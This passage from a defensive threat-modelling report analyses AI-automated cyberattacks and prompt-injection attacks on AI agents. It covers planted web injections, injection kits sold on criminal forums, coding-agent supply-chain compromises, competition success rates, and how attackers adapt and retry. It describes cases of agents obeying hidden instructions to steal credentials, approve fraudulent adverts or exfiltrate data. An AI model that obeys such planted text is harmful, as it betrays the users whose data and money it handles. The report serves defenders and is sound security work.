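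In its next announcement, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, the FBI describes ARTEX as one example of a wider shift towards largely automated attacks. (A presidential order now requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. The FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted.

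Public suspicion has sometimes gone further than the evidence. The first ARTEX alert came out during a series of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the aviation authority, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the tool to those failures.

### How common these attacks are

Security investigators still treated AI-run attacks as exceptional in early and mid-2026. Malwarebytes, a security company, found that human-operated intrusions "still dominated" in 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026). IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* describes a report by incident responders, who concluded that few for-profit crimes yet involved fully autonomous attacks, although AI was speeding attacks up and helping amateurs. Sophos, which protects more than 625,000 organisations, called its May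 case one of the first provable examples of attackers actively using AI to drive their operations.

It is hard to prove that an AI agent carried out an attack, because an agent using ordinary hacking tools leaves much the same traces as a person. Investigators can be sure when they find the attacker's own files, as Sophos did, or when an AI company can read what the attacker typed. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they over-represent attackers who were careless or who used a closely monitored model.

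Anthropic analysed a much larger set of cases, 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, the ability to get AI to carry out the stages of an attack together, separates the most dangerous users from the rest, and that technical skill no longer does. On the forums, by contrast, people who already had technical skill got the most out of AI.

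Both findings could be right. Anthropic studied people who were trying to attack something with a leading model, while Hughes and colleagues studied a much larger group, many of whom only talked about doing so. Someone also has to write a tool before an unskilled person can use it. ARTEX let its users rely on its developer's skill, much as beginners have always used other people's scripts.

### The claim that AI is linked to 84% of ransomware attacks

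A survey of victims produced a much higher figure. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covered the *2026 Ransomware Risk Report* by Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems that control who can log in to a network. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, reports that Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security staff at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

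Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* claims that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way", where the headline uses the word "linked". The company's summary doesn't define "weaponized AI in some way", so the phrase could cover both an attacker who had a chatbot correct the spelling in a ransom note and one who left the whole break-in to an AI agent.

According to the summary, only 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based attack", while 44% said attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84%, the same as the headline figure. This may be a coincidence, but if Semperis combined two separate groups to get the headline figure, then in more than half of those cases the attackers exploited AI inside the victim's network. Such cases matter a great deal to an organisation that runs an AI agent, but they don't show that the attackers had automated their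 own work.

The 84% also seems to be a share of victims, as the CBS article reports, not of attacks. The difference is large because 69% of the organisations had suffered more than one successful attack in a year. If each victim suffered three attacks and AI played a part in one of the three, AI would have affected 100% of victims but only a third of attacks.

Victims are also poorly placed to know how an attacker worked. An employee who sees a well-written email or a fast intrusion may reasonably suspect AI, but a skilled person could have produced either. If specialists can prove AI's role in only a few cases, respondents at about a thousand organisations are very unlikely to have all had proof. Another company's survey, Proofpoint's *65% of Organizations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made Attacks More Effective* (2026), found a lower figure, but it also rests on what victims believed.

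Growth rates have a similar weakness because they do not show what share of attacks use AI. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that attacks using AI nearly doubled in a year, which could describe a rise from 1% of attacks to 2% or from 40% to 80%. An organisation should not use any of these percentages in its threat model as the probability that an attacker will use AI.

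### What a threat modeller can assume

An unskilled attacker may now have a tool that tries known techniques in a sensible order and changes its approach when one fails, so an organisation should no longer assume that such an attacker will make only crude attempts. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August found that attacks had increased in speed and scale but that new methods had not replaced existing ones. An original attack still suggests a skilled group, although that could change within months as models that can build new exploits become easier to obtain.

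Nobody knows how many automated attackers there are. The ARTEX panels and the FBI's alerts justify assuming that there are enough to reach any system exposed to the internet, whether or not its owner is important, but not that they have replaced human attackers. Many ransomware groups still work largely by hand. The security consultancy S-RM dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 the year before, according to DLA Piper's (2026) summary of its report.

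An attacker needs little money to begin. ARTEX is free, and the AI it uses may cost a few dollars per target if laboratory prices are a guide. Instead of breaking in, an attacker can buy access to an organisation that another criminal has already hacked. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* puts the average price of this access at $439 in the first half of 2026. At the earlier rough estimate of $70,000 in ransom per victim, a gang could recover what it spent on access even if only one purchase in 150 led to a completed attack, though it would have other costs. A state can spend far more, so its budget doesn't indicate when it will stop.

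These assumptions will need revising, and a few public figures would help to show when.

| What to watch | Latest evidence | What would suggest a change |
|---|---|---|
| Price of access to a hacked organisation | $439 on average, down from $1,427 | A further fall for organisations of similar size |
| Ransomware attacks that start with an exploited vulnerability | 18%, down 14 percentage points in a year | A sharp rise |
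| Attacks that investigators can show AI ran | Individual cases, plus CISA's uncounted "numerous" | Incident responders publishing a regular share of their caseload |
| Criminal trade in AI tools for cashing out | None on the forums by the end of 2025 | Tools with repeat customers |

Flashpoint attributes the fall in the price of access to an oversupply of automated tools. If that is right, breaking in has become cheaper across a whole market and not just in experiments. But the average price would also fall if sellers were offering access to smaller companies, or if gangs were paying less because fewer victims pay ransoms.

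The Sophos survey of 2,158 victims, however, suggests that criminals have not been using AI to build exploits in large numbers. If they had, the share of attacks that began with an exploited vulnerability should have risen, and it did not. Malicious email and phishing together accounted for half of all incidents. But much of the survey period came before models could build exploits cheaply, and AI may have helped to increase the share of attacks that began with email.

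A working market in cash-out tools would matter most, because banks' checks on payments and the shortage of money mules still limit what criminals can earn from cheaper break-ins.

An organisation can also look for automated attackers in its own logs. According to the FBI, signs of an AI agent include very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. For an email assistant, the equivalent would be a blocked message that is repeatedly reworded and resent within seconds.

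## Attacks on AI agents: how often they occur and how often they succeed

Criminals who use AI still mostly attack people, passwords and unpatched software. The evidence on how often anyone attacks AI agents themselves is mixed. Many websites carry text meant for AI systems to obey, but nearly all of it is crude and much of it is harmless. However, skilled people who set out to break a particular agent usually succeed.

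### What people plant on the web

Prompt injection is easiest to look for on web pages, because anyone can search them. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for it in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each.

A simple search for phrases such as "if you are an AI" mostly finds articles about prompt injection. Google therefore used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by purpose and by whether it looked out of place on its page. People then checked the remaining passages.

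Most of it was mild. Some site owners played pranks, such as telling assistants to change their tone. Others asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, or to stay away. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them, in one case with text that an automated marketing tool had apparently written. One site tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading.

A small number of pages had worse aims, telling agents to send out private data or delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought most of these were experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Security researchers had published much better data-theft prompts in 2025, but Google found little sign that attackers were using them.

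Google repeated the search on different snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But Google gave no count, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600, and three months is a short time to judge a trend.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. That portion covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They added 3,346 results from two services that scan the internet for servers. They reviewed all 31,206 matches and judged 15,387 of them, on 11,722 pages, to be real injections.

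In the Common Crawl data, about one page in 124,000 carried an injection. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across one about every four months. The true rate is higher, because the search missed injections in other languages or in unusual wording. A real agent's exposure also depends on which sites it visits. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, and more common than usual on sites for jobs, shopping and web hosting.

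54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common one, an instruction for an AI system to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. The table shows the apparent purposes of the injections. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiling the AI system's output or disrupting its work | 8,894 | 1,864 |
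| Stopping AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Getting AI visitors to reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing information | 13 | 10 |

Of the 13 attempts to steal information, nine asked only for the agent's own standing instructions.

About 80% of the injections were in content from the site's own operator, and 1.4% were in comments and other contributions from users. Many operators simply wanted AI companies to stop copying their pages, so "attack" is a poor word for many of these injections. The practice was not new. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old copies of most of the affected Common Crawl pages, and about two thirds of those copies already contained an injection.

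### What web scans miss

Scans of public web archives miss attacks sent by email, such as a fraudster's attempt to hijack a particular firm's email assistant. They also miss attacks in private documents, calendar invitations and internal chat. They miss most social media too, because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login.

These gaps matter because they cover the most valuable targets. An email assistant always has access to private information, while an agent that reads public web pages may have none. The scans are good evidence that few people plant serious attacks on public web pages for agents to find, but they are almost no evidence of how often anyone sends an injection to a given inbox.

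The scans also can't show which injections worked. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the company's own monitoring data and found more dangerous pages than Google had described. Some contained instructions meant to make agents send money or follow fraudulent payment links. Unit 42 ranked the pages by intended harm because it had little information about which techniques succeeded.

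One of the pages was a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and fake customer comments. It contained hidden text instructing any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a real review system. Still, the advertiser had a much stronger reason to keep trying than a prankster does, because each advertisement that gets through can bring in money.

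### Injection tools for sale

Some criminals now offer prompt injection tools for sale. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools on criminal forums that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

The calendar tool exploits calendars that add invitations as soon as they arrive. An assistant that summarises its owner's meetings may then read the attacker's text before the owner has accepted the invitation or even opened the message.

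Proofpoint called the tools experimental and had not seen anyone use such techniques regularly or on a large scale. One sample PDF contained an instruction to send out every spreadsheet, but the instruction was in a part of the file that an agent might never process.

The price can't be deterring buyers. The invoice fraudster from the earlier calculation nets $10,000 per success, so one success every five and a half years would pay for the subscription. Proofpoint's explanation is that criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people works so well.

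The low price may also mean that the sellers don't expect the tools to earn much, as Herley inferred from the low prices of infected computers. This argument is weaker for software because sellers can rent the same tool to many customers and still use it themselves.

If Proofpoint is right, attackers will turn to agents when agents become easier or more rewarding to trick than people. Google expects something similar. It thinks attackers used to gain little from hijacking an AI system because the system often couldn't carry out their instructions reliably. More capable agents can carry out those instructions more reliably.

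### Attacks on coding agents and their add-ons

Coding agents already have real victims. They run on developers' computers, which often hold valuable passwords, and developers constantly install software written by strangers.

In August 2025, attackers released altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. When installed on a computer with a coding agent such as Claude Code, these versions prompted the agent to search the computer for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The agent was more a convenience than a necessity, since an ordinary script could have done a similar search.

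A month later, the security company Koi Security reported a malicious add-on that let AI agents send email through a service called Postmark. The add-on worked as advertised, but it also sent its author a hidden copy of every email. The author didn't have to fool a language model. Approving each message wouldn't have protected an owner, because the add-on inserted the extra recipient only after the agent had handed the message over.

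In February 2026, someone attacked Cline, a widely used coding agent. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a bug report could lead to the theft of the credentials used to publish Cline's software. Days later, somebody with stolen credentials published an altered version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' machines without their consent. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before the developers replaced it.

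These attacks were opportunistic, since the attackers didn't choose their victims individually, but they gave the attackers far more access than hidden text on a web page usually does. An organisation that considers only what its agent reads could easily overlook them, because the danger came from what someone had installed.

Researchers also keep finding weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July demonstration by Manifold Security involving Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. Any other extension in the same browser could make Claude start one of nine built-in tasks, and so read the user's email, documents and calendar. An attacker would first have to get a malicious extension onto the victim's browser. Such demonstrations belong in a list of possible attacks, but they don't show how often those attacks happen.

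### What an AI tool contributed to the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in the largest theft known to have involved a company's own AI tool. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied responsibility. Binance's investigation traced the attack back to June, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

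In June an engineer who helped develop Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and move its currency, installed a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September they offered a second engineer a job at a fake company. After an interview with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded files containing malware.

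On 20 October, the hackers took control of two wallet developers' computers from the second engineer's computer, with the help of an internal Binance AI tool. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, adds that the script attacked the service that signs transfers from the wallets. The hackers took more than 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in the first four minutes and were still making transfers nearly four hours later.

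The AI tool therefore helped with one step, getting from one employee's computer to two others. In some reports it has a larger role. Constantin opens by saying that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but they still needed stolen credentials and a script afterwards. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames AI-assisted programming. The first engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool, but the malware came from a malicious advertisement for ordinary developer software, and Binance replaced the engineer's computer months before the theft.

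Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gave a more careful assessment in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. In his view, only the hackers' use of the victim's AI was new. The other steps relied on familiar methods such as a fake recruiter and reused credentials, and "none of it required a model".

The published accounts don't explain how the hackers used the tool. The hackers may have planted instructions for it to read, or typed requests from the computer of an employee who was allowed to use it. In the second case, a prompt injection filter would not have stopped them, because the requests would have come from an authorized user's computer. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the hackers would have reached the other two computers without the tool.

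The theft should therefore not count as a successful prompt injection. But it shows that an organisation's threat model should include an attacker who has taken over an authorised user's computer and can ask the agent for anything that user could.

It also shows how much a targeted attacker can afford to spend. Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, which left the hackers about $3.45 billion. Suppose the operation employed 20 skilled people for five months at $20,000 a month each, for a total of $2 million. It would have been worth attempting with a success rate of about one in 1,700, even if the hackers recovered none of the frozen funds.

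### How often real injections work

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections people had planted on the web would work. They asked 13 models to summarise web pages that each contained one of 100 injections, and presented each page in four forms. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs (about 1.6%).

When the researchers gave the models a page as plain text, the models followed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time, and small models did so 8% of the time. The rate was 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML or a structured snapshot of it, and 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. Code and structure can reveal that a passage is invisible to human readers, which is a sign that it may be malicious. Developers who strip pages down to plain text to save on processing costs remove this clue.

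Long pages caused models to fail the task entirely in about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the runs with the complete response. These failures explain only a small part of the difference in rates. Excluding them raises the HTML rate from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the 3.9% for plain text.

Closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of runs, compared with 5% for small models. In six runs, a model recognised the injection but still followed its instructions.

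These figures are reasonable estimates for crude text aimed at any AI system that might read it, but poor estimates for a serious attack on an agent. The models were only summarising, so when they obeyed the text, the result was usually a spoiled summary rather than a stolen file. Most of the people who wrote the text had probably never tested it on those models.

### Fixed tests, competitions and adaptive attackers

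Laboratory tests often have the same limitation, because the attacks in a fixed test set predate the defence. Developers can also train their models on published attacks, which improves the score more than security.

Attacks can succeed far more often when attackers adapt to a defence than they do in fixed tests. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although earlier tests had found success rates near zero. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers together defeated every defence they faced.

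Public competitions show what many skilled people can do in a limited time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that covered 22 AI agents and 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. But nearly all the agents broke their rules in most of the tests within 10 to 100 attempts, so a developer who reported only the 3% would give customers the wrong idea.

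A later competition was harder for attackers, who also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's reply to its user. Dziemian and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

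AI companies also publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results from a benchmark of particularly strong prompt injections, run by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

Attacks on the same model succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition and 4.7% of the time in the benchmark. The competition counted every attempt, including bad ones, and required the attack to stay hidden from the user. The benchmark used attacks that the testers already knew were strong. An attack success rate depends on the attackers and the rules of the test as well as the model, so an organisation can't compare two products using one number from each company's report.

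Newer models have replaced all of these, and some may resist injection much better. An organisation should look up the results for the model it uses, and check how many attempts the testers allowed and whether they could adapt their attacks.

### Why a low success rate is no guarantee

The earlier calculation for 300 messages to one inbox has a general form. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

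1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 1% and N = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The next table gives the results for other success rates. The last column assumes each attempt costs four cents, the price of an AI-written phishing email in the 2024 trial.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance | Cost of those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 14 | $0.56 |
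| 1% | 63% | 69 | $2.76 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 | $28 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 6,931 | $277 |

A defence that cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.01% would be hard to build, but it raises the cost of a 50% chance of success only from about $3 to $277. That would not deter a fraudster who hopes to make $10,000. The extra attempts may be a bigger problem than the extra cost, because nearly 7,000 strange emails to one address are hard to miss.

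Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction.

**Correlated failures** often make repeated attacks less successful than they would be if each attempt were independent. An agent that ignores a message once will probably ignore the same message the next time. If the result never varies, sending a message 100 times is no better than sending it once. Some tasks are also much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attacker succeeds 2% of the time against half of all deployments and never against the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on each deployment would compromise about 43% of them, compared with 63% if every deployment had a 1% success rate.

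The results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this pattern. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so some of the tests were much harder to beat than the average suggests. This is somewhat reassuring for an organisation only if it knows that its deployment is one of the hard cases.

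Correlated failures do more harm when many organisations use the same agent. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and across several families of models. If an attacker sends one message to each of 10,000 firms with identical email assistants, and each message has an independent 1% chance of success, about 100 firms will be victims. If the assistants all react the same way, a given message has a 99% chance of fooling none of them and a 1% chance of fooling all 10,000. The average number of victims is the same, but an attacker who can test messages beforehand will send only a message that works.

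The formula is too optimistic if attackers learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and each failure raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points. The attacker then needs 29 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 69 without learning.

Attackers can do much of this learning in private. Anyone can install OpenClaw or sign up for a commercial assistant and practise on it, as the operator in Sophos' May case did with security products. The victim then sees only the last few attempts, which succeed far more often than the 1% in the developer's report. Practice helps more when the attacker's copy closely resembles the real deployment, including any filters and instructions the owner has added.

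**Detection** can reduce the attacker's chances considerably, provided that somebody acts on it. Suppose again that each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and that the owner notices 5% of the failures and shuts the attacker out for good after the first one noticed. If q is the chance of noticing a failure, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) · q)

which comes to about 17%, however many attempts he is willing to make. If the owner notices 20% of failures, it falls to about 5%.

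Blocking an attacker is harder than this suggests, because anyone can open another email account. If an attacker can start again nine times from accounts that can't be linked, the chance of success rises from 17% to about 84%. Recognising the attack method therefore protects an organisation better than blocking the sender, though an adaptive attacker will change the method too.

Detection also has to happen before the harm is done. An agent can forward an inbox in seconds, and a warning that arrives afterwards can only help limit the damage. Binance detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026, according to The Straits Times. In June it also caught the first step of the October theft, and it received an internal alert on the day of the theft, but the hackers still escaped with billions.

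## Testing whether a deployment faces only opportunistic attacks

An organisation faces only opportunistic attacks if targeting it specifically would lose an attacker money. Six questions can be used to roughly assess whether this is true for a given AI agent. The first is what an attacker could gain, because the others matter little if the answer is nothing. The last is whether the same attack works elsewhere, because that can outweigh reassuring answers to all the others. The test covers only attackers who want money.

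### 1. What could an attacker gain through this agent's permissions?

The organisation should list everything the agent can read, send, change or buy, including things its job never requires. Each item is worth what a thief could sell it for or what its owner would pay in ransom, whichever is higher.

Some gains are indirect. Herley notes that email accounts often receive password reset links for other accounts. He thought these links were worth little to a thief because bank accounts are hard to empty, but a company's email account may also receive links for its payroll or cloud servers. Similarly, Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, warns that coding agents inherit the developer's privileges, so the list for a coding agent should include everything its developer can reach.

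Access that was hard to exploit used to have little value to attackers. A criminal who broke into a thousand web servers would copy each database and leave, because rewriting each site's login code would have meant learning a different program each time. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet access to five test servers running different software and, with the same instructions for each, told it to capture users' passwords. The model found and altered the login code on all five. An organisation should therefore not leave a permission off the list just because its systems are unusual.

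### 2. Can outsiders see that value?

If outsiders can't find out about the agent, an attacker has to choose targets at random. To test this, the organisation could ask someone who doesn't work on the agent to spend an hour looking through job advertisements, suppliers' case studies and the agent's replies to strangers.

The same clue is much weaker evidence when viable targets are rare. Suppose one firm in 100 is a viable target, and a clue makes an attacker 90% sure he has found one. If only one firm in 100,000 were viable, the same clue would make him less than 1% sure.

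If outsiders can't tell how valuable an organisation is as a target, that protects it only from attackers who must invest a lot of money or effort before they get in. It does little against an attacker who sends every agent a low-effort test injection and studies only the agents that obey.

### 3. Who can put text in front of the agent?

The most obvious potential attackers are people who send the agent email and people who run the websites it visits. For a customer service agent, the attacker may be the customer. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested five widely used models with 100 scripts in which a customer tries to get something valuable out of a service agent. The results depended strongly on the type of business, and airline support was consistently the easiest to exploit of the ten kinds of service tested.

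Other routes are easy to miss. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a text file planted among a user's downloads, with instructions meant to make OpenAI's coding agent Codex install malware. An organisation that lists only email and web pages would have missed this route.

Text can manipulate an agent without containing an instruction. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, planted instructions changed a trading agent's decision 14% of the time, while false news changed it 62% of the time. The agent's job was to act on news, so it could follow its owner's instructions and still do what the attacker wanted. Anyone who can supply facts to an agent therefore belongs on the list. For a trading agent that reads social media, that includes anyone with an account.

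### 4. Can the attacker cash out before someone reverses the gain?

The organisation should compare how long an attacker needs to move the money out of reach with how long the organisation would take to notice the theft and stop him. If an agent can make instant payments on a Friday evening and nobody checks the accounts until Monday, the attacker has the whole weekend to move the money.

Later calculations should use the amount the attacker keeps. Suppose an agent sends $280,000 to a fake supplier, the bank recovers half on average, and the money mules keep $15,000. The attacker's expected net gain is $125,000.

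Some gains require resources the attacker may not have. The weakest attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* could push agents into trades with a single post, but couldn't profit from those trades without capital and access to a broker. Asking how an attacker would cash out therefore also helps narrow down who the attacker could be.

### 5. Can the attacker retry and see the result?

An attacker who can see why an attempt failed can improve the next one. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a program that rewrites failed injections after reading a record of what the agent did. Against an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, one standard injection succeeded in 10% of test scenarios, while the program succeeded in 43% with up to 529 attempts per scenario. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the extra attempts raised the number of successes only from four to six out of 97.

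Each attempt on the open model used about 0.6 seconds of graphics processor time, so all 529 would take about five minutes. Damianakis and Psounis point out that real attackers rarely know so much about a deployment, and that every failed attempt could expose the attacker. Their results are a better guide to how much retrying helps than to how often real attacks succeed.

Attackers may not run out of ideas quickly. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. But those results pool the work of hundreds of people on many scenarios, so one person attacking one agent might do worse.

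An organisation should work out what an outsider learns from each attempt to attack its agent. The outsider learns much more from an automatic reply than from silence, but silence doesn't help much if they can buy the same product and practise on their own copy.

### 6. Does the same attack work on other deployments?

The first five questions treat the deployment as if it were the only one of its kind. Most organisations, however, buy an agent that many others also use. Suppose an attack costs F to develop and c to deliver to each target, and brings in an average of v per target, counting failures. If N deployments share the weakness, the attack pays when

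N × (v − c) > F

Suppose an attack costs $40,000 to develop and four cents per target to deliver, and earns $5 per target on average. Nobody would develop it to use against one firm. If about 8,100 firms share the weakness, the attack breaks even, and at 10,000 firms it makes $9,600 in profit. A budget of $40,000 is realistic for serious work, since it equals the total prize money that drew 464 people to the competition.

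A provider with 10,000 customers therefore faces attackers who would not target any one of those customers alone. The finished attack can still harm those customers.

Security experts had a similar debate about Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared the world's reliance on Windows to a monoculture, a farm that grows only one crop. The paper cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the American consumer market. Worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) could spread quickly through such a population because the people who wrote them could easily guess what the next machine would be running.

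Geer and colleagues distinguished spare systems from systems of a different kind. A spare protects against random faults, such as a broken disk, but not against an attack that works on every copy. A different kind of system might survive that attack. By the same logic, a second AI agent that checks the first adds little protection if both use the same model.

The report had a political purpose: it called for governments to break the monoculture, and its publisher was a trade association that had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust case against the company. Geer lost his job at a security company after the report came out. But Microsoft later adopted part of the technical argument without giving up its market share. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that the company decided to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant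 to worms, and that Geer felt "total vindication".

Address space layout randomisation, a similar defence, puts parts of a program in different places in each computer's memory, so an attack that works on one machine may fail on the next. In Herley's terms, this turns a scalable attack into a non-scalable one. A single provider can use such a defence to make its customers' systems less alike, so customers don't necessarily have to buy different products.

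AI agents can share a marketplace. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the extension surveyed the user's machine and tried to open a hidden connection out of it. The version on Anthropic's channels was safe. Users were at risk because of where and when they got the extension, and the attacker didn't need to know who they were.

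Rival products can also have the same flaw. Trent describes Plugin4Shell, a vulnerability that researchers disclosed in September 2026 in coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google. The agents requested a reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it. A company that used two of these agents for variety would have had the vulnerability in both.

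The models share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models in their competition. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. The most reusable attack was one participant's template, which beat nine models with only small changes.

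These results make variety less useful for AI agents than it was for operating systems. A worm written for Windows usually couldn't run on a Mac, but an attack developed against the strongest model may well work on a different company's weaker one. Choosing a resistant model does protect against attacks developed on weaker ones. The evidence is limited because the sample was only 44 attacks and participants could adapt what worked on one model for use on another. However, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a similar result from an earlier competition, in which a single injection produced violations in 33% to 58% of the behaviours tested on five models.

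Reusing an attack can also fail when the details change. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a false story written about one company's shares worked only 7% of the time when the attacker reused it for another company without tailoring it. That would have been a serious obstacle when people had to do the tailoring, but a language model can now change the names and details for almost nothing.

Shared products also help defenders, because one fix can protect every customer. Cline's developers withdrew the unauthorised version and cancelled the stolen credential on the day that version was published, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. An attacker who relies on reuse has to earn back the development cost before the fix, so N is the number of deployments he can reach by then, which may be far fewer than the number of customers.

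### Three worked deployments

The next step is to multiply the chance of success by the net gain and compare the result with the cost of an attempt. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the method. A manual attempt costs $500 and an automated one costs $5, including finding the target.

Suppose a shopping assistant has a million users, and an attacker plants text in product listings to steer users to a fake seller. The text works on one user in 1,000 (p = 0.1%), and each success nets $20. The expected gain is two cents per user, so even a $5 attack on one shopper would lose money. But the same text shown to all million users would bring in an expected $20,000. Only mass attacks are profitable, and it is worth putting considerable work into the text as long as the attacker does none for individual shoppers.

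A coding agent can publish software updates that 100,000 machines install, and an attempt to hijack it succeeds 1% of the time. Each infected machine is worth $0.15, within the range criminals were paying when Herley wrote. A successful attack is worth $15,000, so an attempt is worth $150 on average. The $500 manual attack then loses $350, while the $5 automated attack makes $145. The software's maker may have no reason to fear criminals who work by hand, but it should expect automated attacks tailored to its agent.

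Suppose a company's payments agent can send money to new suppliers. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and nets $125,000 when it does, each attempt is worth $1,250 on average. A criminal who spent $500 per attempt studying the agent by hand would still expect to make $750, so the company can't assume that it faces only opportunistic attackers.

### Which verdicts are fragile

An organisation could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about the chance of success or the gain. The calculation multiplies the two, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect on the result.

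| Expected gain | A tenth of the estimate | The estimate | Ten times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant, per user | $0.002 | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| Coding agent, per attempt | $15 | $150 | $1,500 |
| Payments agent, per attempt | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |

The $5 attack on the coding agent or the payments agent is profitable in every column, so that conclusion is fairly reliable. It would change for the coding agent only if both estimates were ten times too high, which would reduce the expected gain to $1.50.

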